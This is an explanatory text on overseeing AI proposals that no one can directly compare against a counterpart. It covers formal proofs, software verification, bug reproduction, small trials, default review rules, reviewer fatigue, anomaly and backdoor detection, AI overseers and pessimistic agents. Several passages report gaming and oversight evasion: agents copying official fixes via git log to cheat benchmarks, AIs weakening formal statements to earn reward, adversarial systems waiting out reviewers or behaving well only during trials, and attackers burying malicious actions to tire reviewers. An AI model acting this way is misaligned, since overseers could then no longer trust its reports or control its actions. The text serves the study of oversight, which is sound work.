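Novelty in the literature also differs from novelty to the overseer. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a standard type of move, played further from the edge of the board than usual. It would hardly count as an invention by TasteVal's standards. A plan that combines ten published methods can contain nothing new and still be too complicated for the overseer to predict whether it will work.

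## When can a proposal be checked without comparing it to anything?

A direct check tests a proposal against a requirement instead of against another proposal. It can be easy even when the proposal is too complicated for the overseer to follow. If an AI plans a delivery route, the overseer can confirm that the route reaches every address and add up the distance, without knowing how the AI found it or having another route to compare.

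| Direct check | What it establishes | What the overseer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A statement follows from its definitions and axioms | The checking software, and that the statement means what people intended |
| Program run or proved against a specification | The program meets the specification, on the tested inputs or on all inputs the proof covers | The specification, and the description of the computer the program runs on |
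| Reproducible demonstration of a bug | The program does this on this input | That the behaviour is wrong, and that the set-up resembles real use |
| Small reversible trial | What happened at this scale in this period | That other cases are similar, and that no harm takes longer to appear |

### Proofs that software can check

Direct checks are strongest in mathematics. A formal proof is an argument in a language such as Lean, with steps so small that a program can check each one. Suppose an AI is asked to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof needs a definition of "even", for example that n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k. If a = j + j and b = k + k, the AI can write a + b = (j + k) + (j + k). The checker confirms that the rules of arithmetic allow this rearrangement and that the result fits the definition. It checks a proof with a million steps the same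 way and rejects the proof if even one step is invalid.

The overseer doesn't have to trust a proof's author. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that an AI can harmlessly hallucinate nonsense while writing a proof, because a proof checker will reject it and the AI will have to try again. The checker is a small program that is itself verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get through.

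On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how waves focus. Roughly, it holds that a wave can focus very sharply only for a very short time, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at the worst one. Mathematicians had proved this in two dimensions, but nobody had proved it in every dimension, so an overseer had no earlier proof of the full result to compare with the new one. OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean the next day and announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anyone could then check the proof by running the software. A formal proof can be checked directly, like the x that the agent could reveal in the one-way function example.

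Without a formal version, the overseer again depends on expert judgement. OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that when an internal model attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026, correctness was hard to establish without expert review. This review can take years. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, and his argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a formal version settled its correctness only in November 2026.

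AI has made such formal versions much faster to produce. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026 a large group of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long, and that by November the same work took 30 hours. But only about a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October came with formal proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

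### What a person still has to read

The checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, so a person has to check that the statement means what people intended. If the Lean version of the local smoothing conjecture had covered only two dimensions, for example, the checker would have accepted a correct proof of a result mathematicians already knew.

A small error in a formal statement can make a false claim provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI had to translate into Lean a deliberately wrong argument that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The AI declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a valid theorem. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that specialises in verification,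 also cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its translations, but only 60.5% of all its translations were faithful, so about a third of the accepted statements meant something different from the original.

An AI rewarded for each completed proof has an incentive to weaken the formal statement, because a weaker statement is easier to prove. The overseer can remove this incentive by finalizing the statement before the AI starts.

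Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze) describes a release that lists its twelve main theorems with the axioms each uses, so a reader has twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages. But the reader also has to check the definitions each statement relies on. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast an algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles. If the formal definition of "algorithm" allowed a different program for each size of puzzle, the theorem would be weaker than the one computer scientists care about.

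A formal statement can also be correct but cover only part of an announcement. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to which any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted one. But the six accompanying manuscripts also include an argument that infinitely many counterexamples exist (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). An overseer would have to check that argument separately.

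A correct proof also does not show why a result is true or what it is useful for. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The same method works for programs if someone can write down what the program should do. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

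Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library being tested. Claude proved that, for 239 entry points from existing fuzz tests, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee holds for inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

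Fuzzing could not establish this, because there are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs under 64 MB and a fuzzer can try only a minute fraction of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and that while writing them Claude found hundreds of bugs the fuzz tests had missed.

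The proofs cover only code compiled for one type of processor, so the same library compiled for another type would need a new proof. The property is also modest, because an export program that never crashes could pass even if it skips the last record. Claude proved a stronger property for the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, by showing that the code conforms to the format's published standard. That proof was possible because a precise standard already existed.

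A system can also have bugs in parts that its proof does not cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a program that had a Lean proof and was then tested 105 million times with Claude's help. The tests found no memory errors in the program itself but found two bugs that the proof did not cover, including one in the runtime, the software that the program relies on. Gunton also examines a project to verify parts of a system called SP1 Hypercube, and lists both limits that its developers knew about and gaps found later.

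A more basic error is to prove something about the wrong program. If an AI reads the code and writes its own mathematical description of it, the proof applies to that description rather than to the code. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it returned essentially the method from the original paper. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code with a program that follows fixed rules, because fixing a mistake in one rule corrects every translation that used it. An easier safeguard is to run the description and the real program on the same inputs and look for differences.

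Formal proof can greatly extend what a person can oversee when many tasks share one requirement. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI translated work from Rocq, a proof language, into Lean, another one. People write one generator that produces a specification for each translation, and software checks the translation against it. The human effort stays the same whether the AI translates ten items or ten thousand. Theorem reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. However, a company can't write one generator for all its strategic decisions, because they have no common requirement.

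### Making a bug happen

An AI that reports a bug can often prove the bug exists by triggering it. For the export program, it could start two exports at the same time and show the damaged file. The overseer can repeat this test without having suspected the bug or trusting the AI, provided the AI has not altered the program or the setup.

A failed attempt to reproduce a bug is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If two simultaneous exports collide in only one run out of 20 on average, there is a 36% chance that the bug won't appear in 20 runs. The bug may also depend on timing that is different on the overseer's machine.

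Crashes are easy to recognise as bugs because hardly any program should crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that are harder to recognise, where software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an export that leaves out the last customer still runs without errors and produces a valid file. To show that this is a bug, somebody has to state the rule that the file must contain every customer, and the overseer has to agree with it. Demonstrating a bug also does not establish how serious it is, and most of the real defects that the AI scan found in curl were not security vulnerabilities.

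It is also much easier to show that a bug exists than to show that a repair is complete. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious security flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change anything else. Both models rarely succeeded. The models often blocked only some of the known exploits, or added a fragile safeguard that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. An overseer who reran the original attack and saw it fail could have accepted such a repair.

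### When a test is a counterpart in disguise

Running a program's tests can be a cross-check rather than a direct check if the tests come from one particular solution. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, has this flaw. The model receives a problem report from a real software project and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it has succeeded. Some of these tests check that the rest of the software still works. Others come from the human programmer's fix, and some of those accept only solutions that resemble it.

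OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

| Flaw | Share of the audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
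| Tests require additional functions that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs has a bug that makes it ignore certain annotations in the code. The programmer who fixed it created a function called "get_annotation", and the tests load that function by name, but the description never mentions it. A model could repair the tool perfectly using a function with a different name, and the tests would still fail before checking what the tool does. In another problem, the original fix solved three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

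OpenAI chose to audit problems that o3 found difficult, so the flaw rate for the whole set is probably lower than for the audited problems. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least roughly 16% of the 500 are flawed.

Some models passed flawed tests because they remembered the reference solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" setting that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. On such a problem, a model that has seen the human's answer passes, even though a correct but original solution would fail.

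OpenAI recommended switching to a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted that advice after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer set's 731 problems are also broken. Some of the tests are again too strict, which OpenAI attributes to programmers writing them to confirm one specific change rather than to define what any correct solution must do. Other tests let incomplete solutions pass. For 9.4% of the problems, the reviewing engineers named this flaw most often.

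An overseer can check whether tests secretly depend on a particular solution by asking somebody to solve the same problem in a different way. If the second solution is correct but fails, the tests are checking for resemblance to that particular solution. They might still be useful for confirming a solution that passes, but a failure would be weak evidence that a proposal unlike anything the overseer produced is wrong.

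### Why most plans have no full specification

To check a plan as thoroughly as it could check a proof, the overseer would need a complete statement of what the plan must achieve and avoid. This is difficult even for small pieces of software. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove that the queue works, people have to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, what happens if memory runs out, and which operations must run without interruption. The seL4 operating system kernel has only about 8,700 lines of code, but experts spent years specifying what it should do.

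A business plan involves customers, employees and competitors, and nobody has a model of them as exact as the model of a RISC-V processor. People also discover some of their requirements only when they see a plan violate them. A company might ask for a cheaper record system and realise afterwards that it also wanted one that new staff could learn in a day. In public policy, the people affected may disagree about the goal itself, so someone would have to settle a political dispute before writing a specification. The value of a research plan depends on facts the research is supposed to discover.

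An overseer may still be able to check part of a plan directly. When the company moves its records, a program can confirm that every old record appears unchanged in the new system, but not that the move is worth the money. For professional work without a full specification, OpenAI uses a test called GDPVal, in which trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive, and it still requires the overseer to judge work they could not have produced.

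### What a small trial can show

If nobody can specify in advance what a good result would be, the overseer can try the plan on a small scale and look at the result. The company could move one office's records for a month and keep the old system running beside the new one. Before the trial, it should restore the old system from a backup at least once, because the trial is reversible only if that works.

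A trial also needs a baseline. If the office works faster that month, the reason could be the new system or fewer customers. The company can tell which by choosing several offices at random for the trial and comparing them with the rest. This compares the plan with what would have happened without it, so the overseer still doesn't need a rival plan.

A clean result rules out common failures better than rare ones. Suppose a company with thousands of offices tries the plan in 50 of them, chosen at random, and none loses any data. A plan that destroys data in one office out of ten would pass this trial only 0.5% of the time. One that does so in one office out of a hundred would pass 61% of the time, and could then destroy data in dozens of offices.

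Some failures appear only at full scale. A new system may be fast with 50 offices and collapse with 5,000. People may also respond differently to a large change than to a small one. A chain that lowers its prices in one town might gain customers there, but lowering them everywhere could start a price war.

Delay is a more serious limitation. If a fault takes a year on average to appear, and is equally likely to appear at any moment, a one-month trial has an 8% chance of revealing it, and a three-month trial has a 22% chance. A fault in the program that closes the annual accounts can't appear in a trial from March to May. The overseer can watch for early signs, such as small discrepancies in the monthly accounts, but that requires some idea of what might go wrong. If the plan is unlike anything the overseer has seen, the harmful effect may be one nobody is measuring.

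A system that pursues its own goals could also behave well until the trial is over. If the trial's results become part of its reward, training may teach it to propose plans that do well in trials. For this reason, MONA does not let outcomes influence the overseer's approval.

Some steps can't be reversed at any scale. If the plan includes publishing confidential data, releasing even one customer's file does permanent harm to that customer. The company can rehearse other steps on a copy. For example, it could delete the old records from a duplicate of its system and see whether everything still runs. That would show whether the software needs the records, but not whether a court will ask for one in ten years.

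## What should the overseer do by default with an unmatched proposal?

Direct checks and small trials settle only some cases, so the overseer needs a default rule for the rest. The overseer can accept unmatched proposals, reject them, or flag them as anomalies and hold each one until a human or AI reviewer has examined it more closely.

### Comparing the three defaults

Let p be the chance that a proposal is good, B the benefit of a good one, H the harm from a bad one, and c the cost of a review. The reviewer passes a share *a* of the bad proposals and refuses a share *r* of the good ones. On average, each default is then worth:

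- accept: pB − (1 − p)H
- reject: 0
- review: p(1 − r)B − (1 − p)aH − c

Rejection has a value of zero because the other two values are measured relative to it. If rejecting a bug report would leave customers with damaged files, B includes the damage avoided by accepting the report.

The table uses p = 0.82, B = 10 and c = 1, with a reviewer who passes 10% of bad proposals and refuses 15% of good ones. These numbers are invented, although 82% is also the share of unmatched AI criticisms that scientists rated correct in the peer review study.

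| Harm from a bad proposal | Accept | Reject | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.84 | 0 | 5.93 |
| 200 | −27.8 | 0 | 2.37 |
| 1,000 | −171.8 | 0 | −12.03 |

Accepting is best up to a harm of about 14, review is best from there to about 332, and rejection is best above that. At a harm of 1,000, review is worse than rejection because 1.8% of all proposals are bad and still pass review. This loses an average of 18 points per proposal reviewed, while the good proposals that pass add only 7. A reversible trial can make a proposal worth considering again by reducing the harm.

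The result also depends heavily on what share of bad proposals the reviewer passes. If the reviewer passed half of them instead of a tenth, review would already be worth −12 at a harm of 200.

An overseer can't estimate p from past averages if the system may be adversarial. Suppose 99% of a system's past proposals were good, but nearly all were on minor matters. With p = 0.99 and a harm of 200, accepting is worth 7.9 and reviewing 7.2, so the overseer would stop reviewing. An adversarial system could wait for this and then make a bad proposal where the harm was large. It could also exploit the reviewer's errors, which would raise *a*. Rejection is the only option whose value depends on neither p nor *a*. Consensus sampling does something similar to rejection when it abstains.

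### How carefully people review

The reviewer is often the person who started the agent. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove carelessness, because nearly all of the requests may be safe. The same announcement describes an experiment that gives better evidence of carelessness. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in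 a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own files, but even people three times as careful would still approve more than half of such commands. In the example above, if a reviewer passes 86.4% of the bad proposals and refuses 3% of the good ones, review is worth −24.1 at a harm of 200, which is hardly better than accepting everything unread.

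An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default for many users. The 11% it let through is close to the 10% in the example. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the announcement doesn't give the share of safe commands that the check blocks. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how the check would handle a new kind of harm.

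Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. Some of these rejections may reflect taste, but a plan also gives people more to judge than a single command does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, an agent may have permission to add customers' addresses to a spreadsheet and to share that spreadsheet with a contractor, but doing both would leak the addresses.

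Automatic approval and missing information have both caused damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that script contains.

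A review of 21 proposed permission systems and 5 commercial agents, cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), found that users often had to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated review they couldn't inspect. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to take a middle course. They turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

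### Why reviewing everything can be less safe

If reviewers tire, sending them more proposals can let more bad ones through. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 coding-agent actions, most of them hard to classify. An AI guard gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. With each further request, its reliability fell by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

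| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part, and the pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports that assumption, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

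An attacker can tire the reviewer on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, the tired reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time. When the guard sent only 26%, the reviewer caught the malicious action every time, until the attacker increased the number of harmless actions to about 100. An AI that reports dozens of trivial extra findings could unintentionally have the same effect.

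Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label 125 actions in each of three roles. It labeled 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters.

### Unusual does not mean harmful

If reviewers can't look at everything, the overseer has to choose what they see. One approach is anomaly detection, which picks out whatever differs most from normal behaviour. Every unmatched proposal is new to the overseer in some sense, but many, such as a remark that a variable has a confusing name, are ordinary by wider standards.

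An anomaly detector can find proposals for review but can't decide whether to accept them, because novelty and harm are different properties. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues) defines novelty by how hard a system's outputs are for an observer to predict, and treats harm separately. Deleting a database without a backup is harmful even though it is predictable, and AlphaGo's Move 37 was a good move that surprised people.

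A harmful action can look routine. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to repair software but looked up the official repair in the project's history with a common command, `git log`. When the researchers showed this to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called the lookup a routine step and recognised the cheating only after reading a report that explained the problem.

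An AI reviewer can see that something is wrong without treating it as unusual. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), models sometimes described a fault accurately, such as an invalid checksum, but then concluded that nothing unusual had happened. The three models compared also disagreed about which events were anomalous. When the instructions told them directly that a failure had just occurred, all three called it a failure.

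Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, doesn't need a description of the misbehaviour. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the records of many agents' work into single actions.
2. A language model summarises each action without the details of the task, so that two searches in different programs look alike.
3. The tool places the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together.
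4. It highlights areas where one group of agents has many more actions than the others, and a person inspects examples from those areas.

Comparing groups matters because a rare action is often a response to a rare task. If one model uses "git log" far more than other models on the same tasks, the tasks can't explain the difference. The tool exposed a flaw in the Commit0 coding benchmark that let agents copy the original code. After the maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score dropped from 50.0% to 18.8%.

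In three tests, reviewers who followed the tool's order would have reached the first confirmed case of misbehaviour after 1, 4 and 3 actions on average, compared with 6, 91 and 29 under random sampling. These figures measure how soon reviewers find the first case, not how many they miss. If every group cheats in the same way, comparing the groups won't reveal it. Zhong and colleagues also stress that many of the differences are legitimate, so the tool would highlight a clever new method along with the cheating.

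Oddities are harder to detect in a whole plan. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first averaged the steps of each agent's run and looked for runs far from the norm. This failed, with an F1 score below 0.70 out of 1, because averaging hides a single bad step. Testing whether the steps fitted the task raised the score to about 0.82, but the detector still ignored the order of the steps, so it could pass a plan whose second step ruins the fifteenth. It also performed poorly on new formats.

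### Unusual activity inside the model

A model may also produce an ordinary-looking output in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection compares the model's internal activity on a new case with its activity on cases the overseer trusts. In terms of the informed oversight problem, this is an attempt to use what the model knows without first understanding how it thinks.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two small models to answer as well as they could when a question came with a name from one group, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from another group. The detectors learned what the models' normal activity looked like from easy questions with names from the first group. The researchers then tested the detectors on hard questions with new names from both groups. A typical detector measured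 how far the activity on a question was from the normal average, allowing for how much each part of the activity usually varies.

The study reports each detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On arithmetic, the average over all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97, depending on the task and the model. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, the average was about 0.5, and the best detector reached only 0.76. Normal and anomalous activity differed clearly on arithmetic but hardly differed on judging texts, and no detector worked on every task. An overseer with a new kind of proposal would not know in advance whether detection would work as well as it did on arithmetic or as poorly as it did on judging texts.

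Later methods do better on back doors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a certain trigger. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. They record how each change affects the model's confidence in the new output and in its outputs on trusted examples. If the two rise and fall together, the model probably uses the same mechanism for both. If they don't, the method flags the new output. The reasoning is that a hidden mechanism must not disturb the model's normal work, so it has to depend on parameters that matter little for that work.

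*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found back doors in language models without knowing the trigger, by comparing a suspect model with a reference model whose internal activity matched its own on harmless text. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of back door tested, even when the models disguised their internal activity. The signal was much weaker for politically censored topics in Chinese models.

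Even with an AUROC of 0.98, the overseer must choose between reviewing many good proposals and missing some bad ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are bad, and the detector's scores for good and bad proposals follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 10% of the good proposals catches about 95% of the bad ones, but only 9 or 10 of the roughly 108 flagged proposals are bad. A threshold that flags 1% of the good ones leaves about 17 proposals to review but misses 3 of the 10 bad ones.

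Unmatched proposals could cause more false alarms, because the trusted examples are cases that somebody has already judged and are therefore mostly familiar. Keenan and colleagues found early signs that their method also detects harmless images that are unlike those the model normally sees. An honest model that combines ideas in a new way might trigger the same alarm.

### When an AI overseer can step in

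An overseer can replace an action instead of only flagging it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated online shop where AI agents issued refunds, corrected inventories and wrote to customers. Before each irreversible action, an overseer model saw everything the agent had done. The overseer could let the action go ahead or, once per run, substitute another. Nobody told it whether the run would fail.

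To measure the effect of replacing an action, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment before the replacement. They let the agent continue five times from the new action and five times from its own. The gain from the intervention is the difference in success rate, in percentage points. The net score averages the gain over all 87 runs and subtracts 5 points for each intervention.

| Overseer | Stepped in, runs heading for failure | Stepped in, runs heading for success | Gain on failing runs | Net score |
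|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | +45.5 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +43.5 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | +35.5 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | +32.9 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +30.6 | +18.1 |

The overseers intervened in almost every failing run but rescued fewer than half, so recognising trouble was much easier than knowing what to do about it. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it reviewed complete runs that it knew had failed, but only 30.6 when it had to act live. Most of its live interventions made the agent read another document or order, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. An overseer that explains past failures well may therefore not be as good at preventing new ones, although none of the other three models tested in both roles showed a clear gap.

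The false alarms did no damage here, because the agents still completed their tasks. But 71% of the runs were on course to fail, far more than in most real work. If only 5% of runs were failing, and an overseer stepped in on all of those and on 12% of the others, only 30% of its interventions would be correct.

The conditions also favoured the overseers. The agents made honest mistakes, and a program could check every result. An overseer could work out the correct refund from the documents, which gave it a counterpart to the agent's action. If an agent proposed a plan the overseer could never have produced, the overseer would have to judge it without a counterpart.

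### An agent that assumes the worst

The agent itself could apply a cautious default. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, then looks for the plan with the best worst-case outcome across those models. A mentor, who may be a person, can act in the agent's place.

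Suppose the agent needs storage space and can either delete or archive the company's old records. The table shows the reward for each choice in three possible worlds.

| Possible world | Probability | Delete | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will need the records | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A court will ask for them | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
| The new system fails if anyone moves them | 2% | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first world and deletes the records. With β = 0.95, it also considers the second world and archives them instead. With β = 0.99, it considers all three worlds. Both choices then have a worst case of zero, so it lets the mentor decide. It also sometimes defers at random, more often when the mentor seems likely to achieve much more than the agent would in its own worst case.

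Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. Their proof uses a hypothetical world that is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. The agent can't rule out this world before the event, because everything it observes is the same in both. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the hypothetical world, so the worst-case reward it expects after causing the event is always zero.

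If the agent initially gives the imagined world a probability w, the chance that it never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

With w = 0.001, the guarantee is 99% for β = 0.99999 but disappears at β = 0.999. The agent therefore has to be extremely pessimistic to avoid events it initially considers very improbable.

The guarantee holds only if the real world is among the models the agent considers. With a rich set of models, no computer could carry out the agent's calculation, so the agent is an ideal that practical systems might approximate. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, if the agent's models include the mentor's behaviour and real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and asks for help less and less. They give no limit on how long this takes.

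A very pessimistic agent would avoid scientific breakthroughs as well as disasters, because it can imagine a world in which rewards stop after either one. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a coin and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more often.

Deferring helps only if the mentor knows what to do, and the guarantee doesn't cover disasters that the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person supervising an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the person would never stumble into it alone. Their agent partly avoids this problem because the mentor chooses an action instead of judging the agent's plan. But this discards the agent's plan, even if it was good. The agent is also most likely to defer when every option looks dangerous,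 and the mentor may understand that situation no better than the agent. A mentor who consulted the agent before choosing would face the informed oversight problem again.

A more practical method adjusts the level of caution as results come in. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, always give the agent a safe option, such as doing nothing or deferring. Several weaker overseers score each proposed action and the safe option. An action's penalty Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between each overseer's two scores. The agent then takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of the action's worth and λ sets the level of caution.

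If a plan has U = 10 and the scores of two overseers differ by 3 and 1, the agent prefers the plan to doing nothing (U = 0) as long as λ is below 2.5. After every action, λ changes by η(loss − α), where α is the rate of harm the overseer will tolerate and η sets the step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.5, a harmful action raises λ by 0.475 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.025, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action's increase. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm does not exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In their tests, the measured rates were close to the target.

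The penalty grows with any difference from the safe option, so it also applies to a plan that every overseer considers far better than doing nothing. The rule becomes more cautious only after harm appears, which is acceptable for faulty code but not for a disaster that can happen only once. If the damage from a plan takes a year to appear, λ will keep falling in the meantime.
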